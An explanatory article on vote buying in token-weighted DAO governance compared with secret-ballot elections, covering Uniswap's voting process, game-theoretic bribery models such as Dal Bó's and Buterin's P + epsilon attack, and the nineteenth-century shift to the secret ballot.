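# Vote buying in token-weighted blockchain governance and in secret-ballot elections

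## Vote buying and the two kinds of voting compared

Vote buying, also called bribery, means paying someone to vote a certain way while they keep the right to vote in future. It has a long history in political elections and is also an ongoing concern for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). DAOs run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep in identical copies so that no single operator controls them. DAOs make decisions by vote, and most give members one vote for each tradable digital token they hold.

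Researchers on blockchain governance treat large-scale vote buying as a realistic threat to DAOs, and the same researchers say that it is no such threat to secret-ballot elections. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, set out the contrast in a single paragraph. Bribery, they wrote, is "not considered a realistic concern in secret ballot elections". Buying enough votes to matter would be too hard and too expensive to organize, and it would leave a trail. Rational sellers would also take the money and then vote as they liked. In a DAO, they argued, a buyer can use mechanisms that cost nothing, leave no trace and guarantee fair exchange, an arrangement in which the seller receives payment if and only if the vote goes as agreed. ("Cost nothing" has to refer to the machinery, since the buyer still pays the bribes.)

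For DAOs, this is more a forecast than a description of current practice. Austgen and colleagues did not think that hidden bribery schemes threatened the DAOs of 2023, because a few large holders, known as whales, already decided most votes. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with that work, calls the threat "typically safe to ignore in classical voting" but realistic in DAOs, though it allows that bribery may not be especially useful while whales keep control. It advises designers to plan for bribery as a future risk that grows as voting power spreads out.

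### How a vote works in a DAO

Anyone can open a blockchain account by generating a pair of cryptographic keys on their own computer. The private key signs transactions and the public key identifies the account. Blockchains that let people open as many accounts as they like without giving a name are called "permissionless". A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that holds funds and carries out its rules automatically. A DAO keeps its rules and its common fund, the treasury, in smart contracts, and its members vote to change the rules or spend the money. Many DAOs govern financial services such as exchanges and lending pools. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) cited an estimate of more than $30 billion for the combined treasuries of DAOs.

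A governance token carries the right to vote. The founders typically give some tokens to early users and allocate others to developers and investors, and the tokens then trade on open markets. Each token counts as one vote, however many one person holds.

A proposal at Uniswap, an exchange that runs on smart contracts, shows the sequence. In November 2025 the company behind Uniswap and its associated foundation introduced "UNIfication", a plan that would, among other things, destroy 100 million UNI, the exchange's governance token, from the treasury. Under the rules Uniswap publishes for developers, an account needs the voting power of 1 million UNI to submit a proposal, an amount worth about $6 million at the late December price. The account does not have to own those tokens, because holders can assign their voting power to a delegate, a person or service that votes on their behalf while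 they keep the tokens. At Uniswap a token counts only if its holder has named a delegate beforehand, though holders may name themselves.

Submitting a proposal starts a two-day delay. At the snapshot block that follows, the contract records how much voting power each account has for that proposal, so tokens bought later add no votes. Voting then opens for seven days under the published rules. A proposal passes if it wins a majority and reaches its quorum, a minimum level of support that Uniswap sets at 40 million votes in favor. The UNIfication proposal had drawn nearly 70 million votes within two days, according to Invezz's *uniswap community passes unification proposal 100m uni set to be burnt* (2025), and finished with more than 125 million in favor and 742 against, according to The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025).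 A passed proposal then enters a timelock, a compulsory delay before it takes effect. Uniswap describes the timelock as a security buffer in which the community can review the change and act if needed. After two days, any account can trigger execution, and the contract carries out the decision without an official certifying it.

Other DAOs vary the steps. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 large DAOs on Ethereum, the blockchain that hosts most of the best-known ones. Half vote on the blockchain itself, as Uniswap does, and half on an outside platform. Voting on the platform is free, but a small trusted group usually has to carry out the result and can refuse. Eight of the 48 open voting with no delay, which leaves other holders little time to react to a hostile proposal. In 38, someone can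 cancel a proposal after it is submitted.

Holders usually vote only a small share of a DAO's tokens. Turnout on UNIfication was a little over 20% of outstanding UNI, which Coinspeaker's *Uniswap Approves 100M UNI Burn, Activates Fee Switch* ranked among the highest in the exchange's history. Feichtinger and colleagues found that average turnout across the DAOs they measured was only 5% of total supply, and only 34% even of delegated tokens. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, a companion study of the same 48 DAOs, that 36 of them require holders to register before voting, and that holders in those 36 had registered an average of 21% of outstanding tokens. Turnout is low partly because many of the unregistered tokens are held by exchanges or in lending contracts, which generally do not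 vote them. Anyone trying to win a vote, honestly or not, therefore needs far fewer tokens than the total supply suggests. Uniswap's quorum is 40 million UNI, or 4% of the one billion in issue at the time of the UNIfication vote.

### How a secret ballot works

Before a secret-ballot election, a public authority compiles a register of voters, checking that each applicant exists, is eligible and appears only once. On election day a clerk finds the voter's name, crosses it off and hands over one official ballot paper. The voter marks it alone in a booth and drops it into a box with hundreds of identical papers. Officials open the box and count the papers in front of observers, then publish the totals. The public learns how a district voted, and in many countries also who voted, but nobody can match a paper to a person.

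The voter therefore leaves with no evidence, and a buyer cannot check what a seller claims. Designers of electronic voting found this property hard to reproduce. *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs*, a 2018 Hacking Distributed post by researchers at Cornell, begins its history with schemes that let voters confirm that the system had counted their ballots. Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra pointed out that this confirmation could also serve as a receipt for a vote buyer. Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson then showed that removing the receipt was not enough, and defined a stricter standard, coercion resistance, under which voters cannot prove how they voted even if they cooperate with the buyer. Their protocol needs either a trusted party or a joint procedure among the participants to create the voters' keys. People on a permissionless blockchain create their own keys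 and join or leave freely, so the protocol lacks the key setup it needs.

### Five obstacles to buying votes

The 2018 post gave three reasons why a market in votes normally breaks down: vote buying is usually a crime, the buyer cannot enforce compliance, and the seller has no guarantee of payment. The later papers from the Cornell group added that a large scheme is hard to coordinate and likely to be discovered. Token voting alters each of these five obstacles.

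| Obstacle | Secret-ballot election | Public, token-weighted, permissionless vote |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable votes | Sellers mark the paper alone and can lie about it | The ledger shows which way each account voted |
| Buyers who may not pay | No court will enforce the bargain | The buyer can lock the money in a smart contract that releases it when the vote appears |
| Coordination cost | The buyer must find and pay thousands of people, usually through middlemen | One contract can make the same offer to every holder at once |
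| Detection | Thousands of people know about the scheme, and any of them can report it | Anyone can see a simple buying contract, but more elaborate software can hide the purchases |
| Punishment | Police can trace and charge the people involved | Accounts carry no names, and holders live under many legal systems |

The case is strongest on verification and payment, because it follows from how the systems work. Where a DAO does not let voters change their votes, the buyer can pay immediately. Where voters can change them, Hacking Distributed noted, the buyer has to hold back some or all of the money until voting closes. This slows the scheme but does not stop it. Low turnout also makes coordination easier for the buyer, since people who were not going to vote anyway see no loss in selling.

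A public ledger makes ordinary vote buying easier to detect than in an election. The 2018 post acknowledged that outsiders could probably tell how many votes a simple contract had bought, and that parties who wanted to protect the platform might block it. The claim that bribery in DAOs leaves no trace depends on the Dark DAO, a hidden scheme in which software, rather than a trusted middleman, buys the votes and enforces fair exchange.

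Punishment has the weakest support of the five. Hacking Distributed claimed only that pseudonymous accounts and awkward jurisdiction give "(some) cover" against prosecution. Citing a 2001 law review article, Fábrega and colleagues added that vote buying is increasingly legal in shareholder voting and so may well be legal in DAOs. This is an inference from company law, unsupported by any court ruling on a DAO. Feichtinger and colleagues also observed that most delegates are publicly known, at least by a pseudonym, and risk losing their reputation, the income that depends on it and possibly their liberty if they take bribes.

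People still buy votes in secret-ballot elections in many countries, and Fábrega and colleagues cited a ranking of 82 countries by how often voters receive bribes. When they call the threat safe to ignore, they mean that people who design voting rules for large secret-ballot elections can leave it out of their calculations. Austgen and colleagues used quadratic voting as an example. Under this rule, a voter's influence grows with the square root of what the voter commits, so 100 tokens give 10 votes and 10,000 tokens give 100. Small voters therefore count for more per token, and they may be cheap to bribe, so the same bribery budget can buy more influence. Theorists of ordinary elections knew about this weakness but did not consider it a practical limitation because they did not expect collusion on the necessary scale. Austgen and colleagues argued that the same assumption is not safe for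 a DAO.

### Four features that come bundled together

Discussions of "token voting" usually conflate four separate features. These tend to occur together, but a DAO can have some without the others, and each could plausibly affect bribery differently.

In token-weighted governance, each token carries one vote, so people with more tokens have more votes. A vote buyer in a national election gets one vote per deal, while a buyer in a DAO may get a tenth of all votes from a single holder. Such concentration is normal. In 39 of the 48 DAOs in the companion study by Pahari and colleagues, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power.

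Token holders can sell the token and the vote with it, or hand the voting power to a delegate and keep the token, whereas citizens cannot sell or lend their place on the electoral register. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a study of democracy in DAOs, cites preliminary evidence of voters who held tokens only for the duration of one proposal. Weighted votes do not have to be transferable, however. DXdao members, for example, hold unequal amounts of a governance token that they cannot transfer.

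Public ballots let a buyer check that the voters they paid voted as agreed. In 47 of the 48 DAOs, everyone can see each vote as soon as it is cast, along with a running total. The exception is Illuvium, which encrypts votes until the close and then publishes them all. That may reduce the influence of an early lead on later voters, but a buyer who waits a few days can still check every vote they bought.

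A blockchain vote that anyone can enter without proving their identity has no electoral register. Only two of the 48 DAOs, Goldfinch and Nexus Mutual, check who their voters are. Such checks reduce participation, and holders have registered just 0.43% of Goldfinch's tokens to vote.

Open entry also explains why DAOs count tokens rather than accounts. If accounts are free, a rule of one vote per account would let whoever opened the most accounts win, whereas people cannot create tokens at will. Quadratic voting has the same problem. It gives each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens, so a holder with 10,000 tokens in one account has 100 votes. Spread evenly over 100 accounts, the same tokens give 1,000 votes, and over 10,000 accounts they give 10,000, the same as under one token, one vote. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, proved that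 transaction fees and minimum balances do not solve this. They lower the number of votes per token, but the voting power of a large holder who splits optimally still rises in proportion to tokens held. Without some check on identity, then, no rule based on account balances alone reliably prevents people with more money from getting more votes.

Shareholder meetings are a useful comparison because they have two of the four features. Votes come with shares, and shares are traded on a market, but the owners hold them through companies and brokers who know their names, under a developed body of law.

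### What does not count as vote buying

Token purchase means buying the governance tokens themselves, and the votes with them. People who buy tokens to push through a harmful proposal bear the loss if it ruins the tokens' value, unless they can sell or hedge in time. A vote buyer leaves that loss with the sellers, who still hold the tokens. The literature does not always distinguish the two practices. Pahari and colleagues use the heading "Vote Buying" for a July 2024 episode at Compound, a lending service, but in their account the attackers gathered more than 680,000 tokens by purchase and loan and did not pay other holders for their votes. Feichtinger and colleagues make the distinction more carefully, using "bribing" only for attacks that gain votes without gaining the tokens.

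Coercion uses a threat instead of a payment, but a coercer needs the same proof of how someone voted as a vote buyer does. Many of the vote-buying tools that Hacking Distributed described would therefore work equally well for a blackmailer, and a system that denies this proof to buyers also denies it to coercers.

Lobbying is an attempt to change what a voter or representative wants, through argument, access or pressure. A company that spends money to persuade Uniswap's delegates in a public forum is lobbying them. If it pays a delegate on condition that they vote yes, it is buying a vote. That vote may be cheap, because delegates often vote with far more tokens than they own and so lose little if the token's price collapses.

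A campaign promise also offers people something of value, but the benefit depends on the result and goes to supporters and opponents alike. UNIfication worked this way, since destroying 100 million UNI gives every remaining token a larger share of the total, including the tokens used to cast the 742 votes against it. DigixDAO's token holders likewise voted to dissolve the organization and return its treasury to all holders. If that proposal had shared the money only among accounts that voted yes, each holder's payment would have depended on their own vote, making it a bribe paid out of the treasury.

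## Game theory of buying votes

The five obstacles all affect whether a buyer and a seller can make a deal for a vote and keep to it. Game theorists have mostly assumed that they can, and asked how much the vote would then cost. They usually find that it costs very little, often a small fraction of the harm that the vote does to the people selling it. Economists worked out most of the reasoning for committees, legislatures and juries rather than for blockchains.

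### Why sellers accept less than the harm

Suppose a proposal would do a group total harm H if it passed, and one member would bear a share s of it. A buyer offers that member a payment b for a yes vote. The member keeps all of b, but the vote affects whether the harm occurs only if it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome. If p is the probability of being pivotal, the expected harm to the member from selling is p × s × H, and any offer above that amount is worth taking.

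The share s lowers the price because sellers ignore the harm to everyone else, which economists call an externality. For a token holder, s is roughly the fraction of all tokens that person owns. Suppose 101 people would each lose $10, for a total harm of $1,010. A buyer who pays 51 of them $10 each has a majority for $510, and the other 50 get nothing for their loss. The probability p of casting the deciding vote lowers the price much further. If p is 8% for each member, 80 cents covers the expected loss, and 51 votes cost about $41. A bribe to a sole decision maker has to cover the whole harm, because that person bears all of it and always decides.

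However, the 8% depends on what the other members do, which depends on the offers they have received, so a clever buyer can lower it.

### Capture for almost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004, published in a journal in 2007) shows how a buyer can push the cost of buying votes toward zero. In its example, a property developer wants to buy a green space from the three neighbors who own it. Each neighbor would lose $10 from the sale, and two yes votes are enough to approve it. The developer offers each neighbor one cent for a yes vote, plus $10 if that vote is decisive, which happens when exactly one of the other two also votes yes. The table shows what one neighbor ends up with.

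| How the other two vote | Neighbor votes no | Neighbor votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | +$0.01 |
| One yes, one no | $0 | +$0.01 (loses $10, receives $10.01) |
| Both yes | −$10 | −$9.99 |

Voting yes leaves the neighbor a cent better off in every row, so it is a strictly dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do. All three neighbors therefore vote yes, and the proposal passes 3–0. Because no single vote was decisive, the developer owes none of the $10 payments and pays three cents in total, while the neighbors together lose almost $30.

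Without the offers, the neighbors would have rejected the sale. A single owner would have demanded $10. Splitting the decision among three people therefore made it cheaper to corrupt, though most people expect the opposite. The sale can also be wasteful, because it goes through even if it is worth only a dollar to the developer.

The scheme works for a committee of any size and any majority rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive, so the developer owes everyone $10. In a larger committee, she only needs to approach one more member than the minimum needed to pass the proposal, because then no single vote decides the result. The scheme works whether or not members know about each other's offers, since a dominant strategy does not depend on what others have been promised. Talking it over doesn't help the members, because even if they all promise to vote no, each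 gains a cent by breaking the promise. They are in a prisoner's dilemma with several players.

### When capture stops being free

Dal Bó then removed his assumptions one at a time. Secrecy makes the largest difference. If the developer sees only the result, she can pay only for the result. A member then receives the bribe only if he also suffers the harm, so he compares p × b with p × $10. The probability cancels out, and the bribe has to exceed the full loss. She needs two votes and pays $20. In a committee of N members, she pays the loss multiplied by the smallest majority. *B-Privacy* (2025) draws the same contrast for weighted voting. A bribe tied only to the winner influences a voter in proportion to the voter's chance of changing the result, while a bribe tied to a visible ballot has its full effect.

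Real secret ballots also publish totals, so a buyer can tie payments to the vote share. Dal Bó found that complicated schemes of this kind can, in theory, again win the vote for negligible bribes. They are fragile if voters randomize, and they work only when everyone knows about the offers. Dal Bó noted that someone rigging a general election this way would probably have to advertise the bribes in the mass media. A buyer on a blockchain could advertise them by publishing a contract.

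Capture also stops being free when voting yes costs the voter something whatever the result. A legislator may lose the next election over the vote, and other people dislike voting yes. Call that cost c. The developer can offer all three members slightly more than c, plus $10 if their vote is decisive. If all three vote yes, no single vote is decisive, so she pays about 3c in total. Or she can buy two members at $10 + c each. If c is $2, the first option is cheaper, at about $6. If c is $30, buying two members is cheaper, at $80.

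Dal Bó used this to explain why democracies keep citizens' votes secret but publish legislators' votes. Citizens answer to nobody for their ballot, so c is close to zero. Public voting would let a briber capture the vote for free, and secrecy raises the price to $20. Legislators answer to constituents, and if c is high enough, publishing their votes makes bribery no cheaper and lets constituents remove the corrupt ones. By that reasoning, pseudonymous holders who vote their own tokens resemble citizens, and well-known delegates are closer to legislators.

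Members can also defend themselves if they can sign binding contracts before the offers arrive. By agreeing that anyone who votes yes pays those who vote no, they can raise the price of capture as high as they like. Dal Bó suggested that political parties do something similar by disciplining their members. A weaker remedy is a secret preliminary vote on whether to require unanimity. Capture is then no longer free, though it may still cost little. If all three members must agree to the change, the developer only has to pay one of them $10 to block it. If any one of them can force the change, she must compensate all three, but that rule gives every member a veto and would paralyze most committees.

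Dal Bó also suggested that costless capture could explain an old puzzle about lobbying, which is why interest groups seem to spend so little on favors worth vastly more. He cited American data in which the ratio of benefits to spending is around 10,000. This is weak support, because the same ratio would appear if the spending bought hardly any of the benefits.

### The P + epsilon attack

In January 2015, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described a bribe similar to the decisive-vote bribe in *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015), crediting the idea to Andrew Miller. The target was SchellingCoin, a proposed way of bringing facts about the outside world onto a blockchain. Participants vote on whether a statement is true (1) or false (0), and everyone who sides with the majority receives a reward, P. Participants are meant to vote truthfully because they expect others to.

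Suppose the statement is false. An attacker publicly commits to pay P plus a small amount ε to everyone who votes 1, but only if the majority votes 0. If the majority votes 1, the attacker owes nothing.

| What most others vote | Reward for voting 0 | Reward for voting 1, no attacker | Reward for voting 1, with the attacker's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | 0 | P + ε |
| 1 | 0 | P | P |

With the promise in place, voting 1 pays more in both rows. Everyone votes 1, the false statement wins, and the attacker pays nothing. Like Dal Bó's developer, the attacker promises to compensate voters in the one case where doing as asked would hurt them, and that case never occurs because everyone does as asked.

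The decision itself harms the neighbors in Dal Bó's game, whereas SchellingCoin's voters have no stake in the truth in the model and lose only if they end up in the minority. P + epsilon therefore applies to systems that pay people for agreeing with one another, but not to ordinary DAO proposals, where nobody earns a reward for voting with the winners.

Buterin extended the attack to Bitcoin-style mining, in which computers compete to extend the ledger and earn a reward only if others build on their version. If the reward is 25 bitcoin, an attacker could promise 25.01 to anyone who mined on a fraudulent version that lost. Miners would all join it, so it would win and the attacker would owe nothing. Newman (2023) argued in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* that bribing a majority of miners gets cheaper as mining power spreads out, because each small miner bears little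 of the damage.

Buterin considered several defenses, most of which had weaknesses. Voters could agree that 51% will vote truthfully and 49% will vote for the attacker, so that the group collects both the reward and the bribe. But each truthful voter would then gain by switching to the attacker's side, so the agreement would collapse. If each round of voting decides who deserved the previous round's reward, the attacker has to corrupt many rounds, though corrupting one distant round can undermine the earlier ones. Large deposits work better. If minority voters lose their deposits when a vote is close, the attacker has to promise a bribe larger than the deposit, and few attackers can do so credibly.

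Buterin also acknowledged that mining had survived despite the flaw. Perhaps enough miners were altruistic to make attackers doubt that they would succeed. This is a reason to be cautious about all models of this kind, because a strategy that was strictly dominant in theory had not led to collapse in the one large system where people could have tried it.

### Why buyers pay more people than they need

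Decisive-vote bribes are complicated, and a buyer may be able to offer only a flat price for a yes vote. In the earlier example, where three neighbors each lose $10 if the proposal passes, the developer might offer each of them $1. If they all expect a 3–0 result, each may as well take the money. But if only one neighbor votes yes, the proposal fails, and neither of the other two gains by switching, because that would bring in $1 and cost $10. A flat bribe can therefore succeed or fail depending on what the members expect of one another. Dal Bó, who required a yes vote to be the dominant choice, concluded that a buyer limited to flat bribes has to pay two members in full, $20 in all.

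*Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) describes a much cheaper scheme for the buyer. In its model, each member's loss if the proposal passes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only that member knows it. The buyer publicly offers the same bribe b to as many members as she likes. She wants the proposal to pass for certain, even if the members settle on the voting pattern that is worst for her.

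If the buyer approaches only two of the three members, the third votes no, so each of the two knows that their own vote is decisive if the other accepts. A member whose loss is close to 1 will turn down anything much below 1. To be certain of winning, the buyer must pay each of the two 1, or 2 in total.

Now suppose she approaches all three. Members with small losses accept and those with large losses refuse, so there is some cutoff v below which people sell. Because losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each member accepts with probability v. A member is decisive when exactly one of the other two accepts, which has probability 2v(1 − v). Someone whose loss is exactly v is indifferent when the bribe equals the expected harm:

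b = v · 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v)

The right-hand side rises from 0 to a peak at v = 2/3, then falls back to 0 at v = 1. The peak is 2 × 4/9 × 1/3 = 8/27, or about 0.30. If the bribe is below that, members can settle on a cutoff at which the proposal often fails. If it is slightly above, the member at any cutoff prefers to sell, so the cutoff climbs until everyone accepts. The buyer then pays just over 3 × 8/27 = 8/9 in total, which is less than half the price of buying two members and less than the three members' average combined loss of 1.5.

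Paying an unneeded third member saves money because it makes each member's vote less likely to be decisive. Louis-Sidois and Musolff proved that the cheapest safe strategy with equal bribes always buys at least about 50% more votes than the rule requires, or the whole committee if it is too small for that. The buyer should pay more members when they are more uncertain about one another. If their losses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, she should pay everybody.

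The saving grows with the size of the committee. For evenly spread losses, the formula reduces to the number of votes required, multiplied by the chance of getting exactly that many when each member accepts with probability equal to the required share. In a committee of 101 that needs 51 votes, the total is about 4, or 0.04 per member, whereas paying a bare majority in full would cost 51. In a committee of 1,001, the total is between 12 and 13, so about ten times as many voters cost only about three times as much to buy. Requiring unanimity removes the discount, as in Dal Bó's model.

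If members vote one after another in a known order and see the earlier votes, bribing a large committee costs even less. Early voters take the bribe and count on later voters to stop the proposal. With 101 members the total is just under 2, and it never exceeds 2, however large the committee. In a committee of three, sequential voting raises the total from 8/9 to 1.5. DAO votes with a running total are somewhat similar, but holders choose when to vote and nobody knows the order.

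All of this depends on the members seeing the offers. If the buyer approaches people in private, she cannot convince them that she has bought more votes than necessary, because she could save money by promising a large majority and secretly paying only a bare one. Each member therefore expects to be decisive and demands the full price. An earlier version of the paper, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019), opened with Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader who tampered with a jury in 1962. According to a former associate, he tried to reach as many jurors as possible, offered modest rewards (one juror settled for help with a promotion) and kept going after a juror had reported him. The example illustrates the theory well, but a single case is weak evidence. Hoffa also went to prison for the tampering, as vote buyers usually do under ordinary law when their offers become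 public.

### Two buyers

A buyer who faces a rival has another reason to buy more votes than needed, which is that it can be cheaper. In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) modeled one buyer making offers first and the losing side then getting a last chance to attack the winning coalition. Suppose there are nine legislators who do not care how they vote, five votes are needed, and the rival will spend up to $20. If the first buyer pays only five legislators, the rival needs to win over just one, so each must receive $20, for a total of $100. If the first buyer pays all nine, the rival must win over five, so $4 each is enough to deter the rival, for a total of $36. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, showed that their condition for when a bare majority is cheapest was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and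 Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the error and repaired the result by assuming that the winner does not bribe every member of the coalition. The main finding, that buying a supermajority can be cheaper, stands, and a laboratory experiment by Fehrler and Schneider, *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (2019), also produced supermajorities.

*Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) found that competition between buyers, which raises the price of most goods, may or may not raise the price of votes, depending on what the buyers can offer. In its model, two parties take turns bidding, and neither can lower or withdraw an offer. In one version, they make up-front payments, which depend on how the recipient votes but not on who wins. In the other, they make campaign promises, which the winner must honor regardless of how the recipient voted.

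Their example has three voters and bids in whole dollars. Voters 1 and 2 prefer party X, by $3.10 and $2.10, and voter 3 prefers party Y by $5.10. Winning is worth $2.20 to X and $4.20 to Y. With campaign promises, Y offers voter 2 $3 to change sides. X keeps the vote by offering $1, because voter 2 already prefers X by $2.10. Y raises its offer to $4, and X raises its offer to $2. Y would have to promise $5 to win the vote, which is more than winning is worth to it, so it gives up. X wins, and voter 2 collects $2.

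With up-front payments, Y offers $1 a vote. X could match that and spend $2 on two votes, but Y would then raise its offer to $2 a vote, which X cannot afford. X would have to pay for any vote it had bought even if it lost, so it never bids. Y wins for $2, although two of the three voters preferred X, and voter 1 gives up an outcome worth $3.10 for at most $1.

In general, with up-front payments, the party that values winning more wins regardless of what voters want, and it pays each seller no more than about the smallest unit of money. With campaign promises, preferences near the middle of the electorate affect who wins, and some of those voters can receive much more. Neither method is reliably better for total welfare. Once the parties' own gains are counted, Y's victory in the example is worth $9.30 to everyone combined, compared with $7.40 if Y loses.

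The model by Dekel and colleagues makes strong assumptions. It treats vote buying as "allowed and free of stigma", so it leaves out punishment and shame. Buyers fully control the votes they pay for, and voters are not players in the game but sell to whoever bids more. Dekel and colleagues defended this treatment of voters by adding a few who choose at random. With 10,000 such voters in a much larger electorate, nobody else has more than about a 0.8% chance of being decisive, so a person with $100 at stake would sell for 80 cents. They also cited Anderson and Tollison (1990), who reported small payments for votes in Britain and the United States before the secret ballot. Those payments are consistent with the model, but vote buying was never fully legal in either country, so this evidence is not a direct test of it.

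Prices behave differently when voters care how they vote and not only who wins. A companion paper, *Vote Buying II* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky 2006), models legislators who have this concern and lobbyists with fixed budgets. If the budgets are large enough, the winner is roughly the lobbyist with the larger total of budget plus half the combined strength of legislators' preferences for its side. Preferences count for only half because a lobbyist who outbids a rival for one legislator frees the money the rival had committed there, which the rival can then spend on someone else. Even so, every legislator's preferences affect the result, and a lobbyist with a minority on its side has to pay enough to overcome the preferences of the members it wins over.

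### What the models need

| Model | What the buyer must see | What the other side must believe | What voters care about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive-vote bribes (Dal Bó) | Every vote | The buyer could pay large sums that will probably never fall due | The result |
| P + epsilon (Buterin) | Every vote | The same | The reward |
| Flat bribes to a large majority (Louis-Sidois and Musolff) | The votes of those bribed | The buyer really has made all these offers | The result |
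| Coalition against a rival (Groseclose and Snyder) | The votes of those bribed | Payment follows the vote | How they vote |
| Up-front bidding (Dekel and colleagues) | Nothing more, since she controls the votes she buys | Payment follows the sale | In effect, only money |
| Campaign promises (Dekel and colleagues) | The result | The winner keeps its promises | The result and the promised benefit |

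Every scheme in the table except the last, campaign promises, requires the buyer to verify how each person voted. Buyers can do this on a public ledger but not with a secret ballot. Campaign promises are legal and common in elections.

Under Dal Bó's scheme, a buyer needs far more money than she expects to spend. His developer expects to spend three cents, but if exactly two neighbors vote yes she owes $20.02, and the neighbors must believe she could pay it. For 101 members with $10 at stake each, she needs a reserve of about $510 but expects to spend about a dollar. In an earlier working paper version, Dal Bó (2000) found that doubts about whether the buyer can pay may weaken her influence, while a reputation for wealth may save her money. Louis-Sidois and Musolff noted that their flat bribes suit a buyer who can show less money. For 101 members whose losses range up to $10, she spends about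 $40 and needs only that much in reserve. Under either scheme, a smart contract could convince voters that the buyer can pay, since anyone can check that it holds the money.

The assumption that voters care only about the result is the most doubtful one for real people. Suppose selling a vote also causes each member a dollar's worth of discomfort, whatever the outcome. Each bribe then has to rise by a dollar. The buyer would approach about 71 members instead of all 101, but by Louis-Sidois and Musolff's formula her bill would rise from about $40 to about $125. About $71 of that pays for the discomfort and $54 for the expected harm. Unlike the expected harm, the discomfort doesn't shrink when a vote is unlikely to decide the outcome, so modest moral or reputational concerns can make up more than half the price of a vote, though holders without such concerns would still sell cheaply.

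Talking to each other doesn't help voters against decisive-vote bribes, but it can defeat flat bribes if they know how much each of them stands to lose. In a group of three who would each lose exactly one half, two can agree to hold out while the third takes the money, and the buyer must again pay two members in full. If members are unsure of each other's losses, the agreement fails because nobody can be sure who will stick to it. In theory, binding contracts among voters work against both kinds of bribe, and the technology that makes a buyer's promise credible would let token holders lock up deposits that they forfeit if they sell their votes. But they would have to organize and fund this before any buyer appeared, and each would gain by leaving the work to someone else.

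## Vote buying in political elections

Most of the game-theoretic schemes depend on a buyer who can see how each person votes. British and American elections met that condition for much of the nineteenth century, until reformers made the ballot secret. Records from before and after the change show how unverifiable votes, the first of the five obstacles, affect vote buying.

### The market before secrecy

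Until 1872 a British voter usually went to a table in a public place, often in front of the town hall, and named a candidate aloud. Party agents listened while a clerk wrote down the voter's name, occupation and address beside the choice (Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq, 2016, *An Introduction to Special Issue*). Candidates paid for votes with cash, jobs, food and drink. According to History Today's *Voting Before the Secret Ballot*, two candidates at a Liverpool by-election in 1830 allegedly spent more than £100,000 on bribes between them, and voters who held out until the last moments of a close poll could sometimes get £100 or more. Those late prices fit the theory, because anyone could keep count of a public poll, so a voter who had waited knew that the remaining votes might decide the result.

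Most American states used paper ballots, but the parties printed them, in distinctive sizes and colors. A party worker could hand a voter a colored ticket, follow him to the ballot box and pay him on the way out. *From Open to Secret Ballot* (Aidt and Jensen, 2012) cites an 1892 estimate that 16% of Connecticut's voters were for sale, at prices from $2 to $20. In Indiana, which had no voter registration, "floaters" sold their votes to whichever party bid highest, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Vote That Failed*.

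Vote prices of several dollars far exceed the pennies that some of the models predict, perhaps because rival parties bid for the same voters and made their offers in private.

Scholars disagree about how common vote buying was. Philip Converse, a political scientist who drew on the reports of reformers, thought that fraud of all kinds accounted for between 30% and 75% of the vote in some city centers. DeBats, in *Vote Buying in Nineteenth Century US Elections*, answers that much of the evidence is anecdotal and comes from losing candidates or from people who wanted to change the rules. He found no accusations of bribery in newspapers or court papers after the elections he studied in Alexandria and Newport, two towns that voted aloud. No ward there had more than 614 voters in a day, few enough for neighbors and rival agents to watch closely. Open voting let buyers check how the people they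 had paid voted, but it also let opponents look for bribery. However, the lack of accusations in newspapers is weak evidence against bribery if both parties were buying votes.

### What the secret ballot changed

The political scientist Stein Rokkan divided ballot secrecy into two conditions. Voters must be able to hide their choice from people they do not want to tell, and they must be unable to prove it to people they do want to tell. The first condition is enough to protect a tenant who fears retaliation. Only the second stops voters who want to sell their votes, and it is close to what cryptographers later called coercion resistance.

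Governments met these conditions gradually. The Australian colony of Victoria introduced identical official papers in 1856, Britain adopted paper ballots in 1872, and Massachusetts in 1888 became the first American state to use the "Australian ballot" statewide. British courts could still trace a paper to a voter if someone challenged the result, and voters who could not read told the clerk their choice, often where party agents could hear. When Teorell and colleagues wrote in 2016, Swedish parties still laid out their own ballot papers in the open, so voters could let others see which one they took. Nobody suspected systematic abuse there, which suggests that something besides secrecy also limits bribery.

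In 1889 the legal scholar John Wigmore predicted that buyers would stop paying once they had to take the seller's word for how he had voted, and that "the offence will soon disappear". Heckelman's *The secret ballot protects the incumbency advantage* opens with this passage.

Kam (2016), in *The Secret Ballot and the Market for Votes at 19th-Century British Elections*, estimated that the secret ballot cut the price of a vote in Britain by half, to less than the going wage. He collected bribe prices and campaign spending from more than 500 parliamentary elections, using the petitions that losing candidates sent to the House of Commons between 1820 and 1906. The fall fits the theory that buyers who can't verify votes will pay less for each promise because they expect some sellers to cheat. But candidates also moved a larger share of their money into food and drink for voters and into paying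 likely supporters to turn up.

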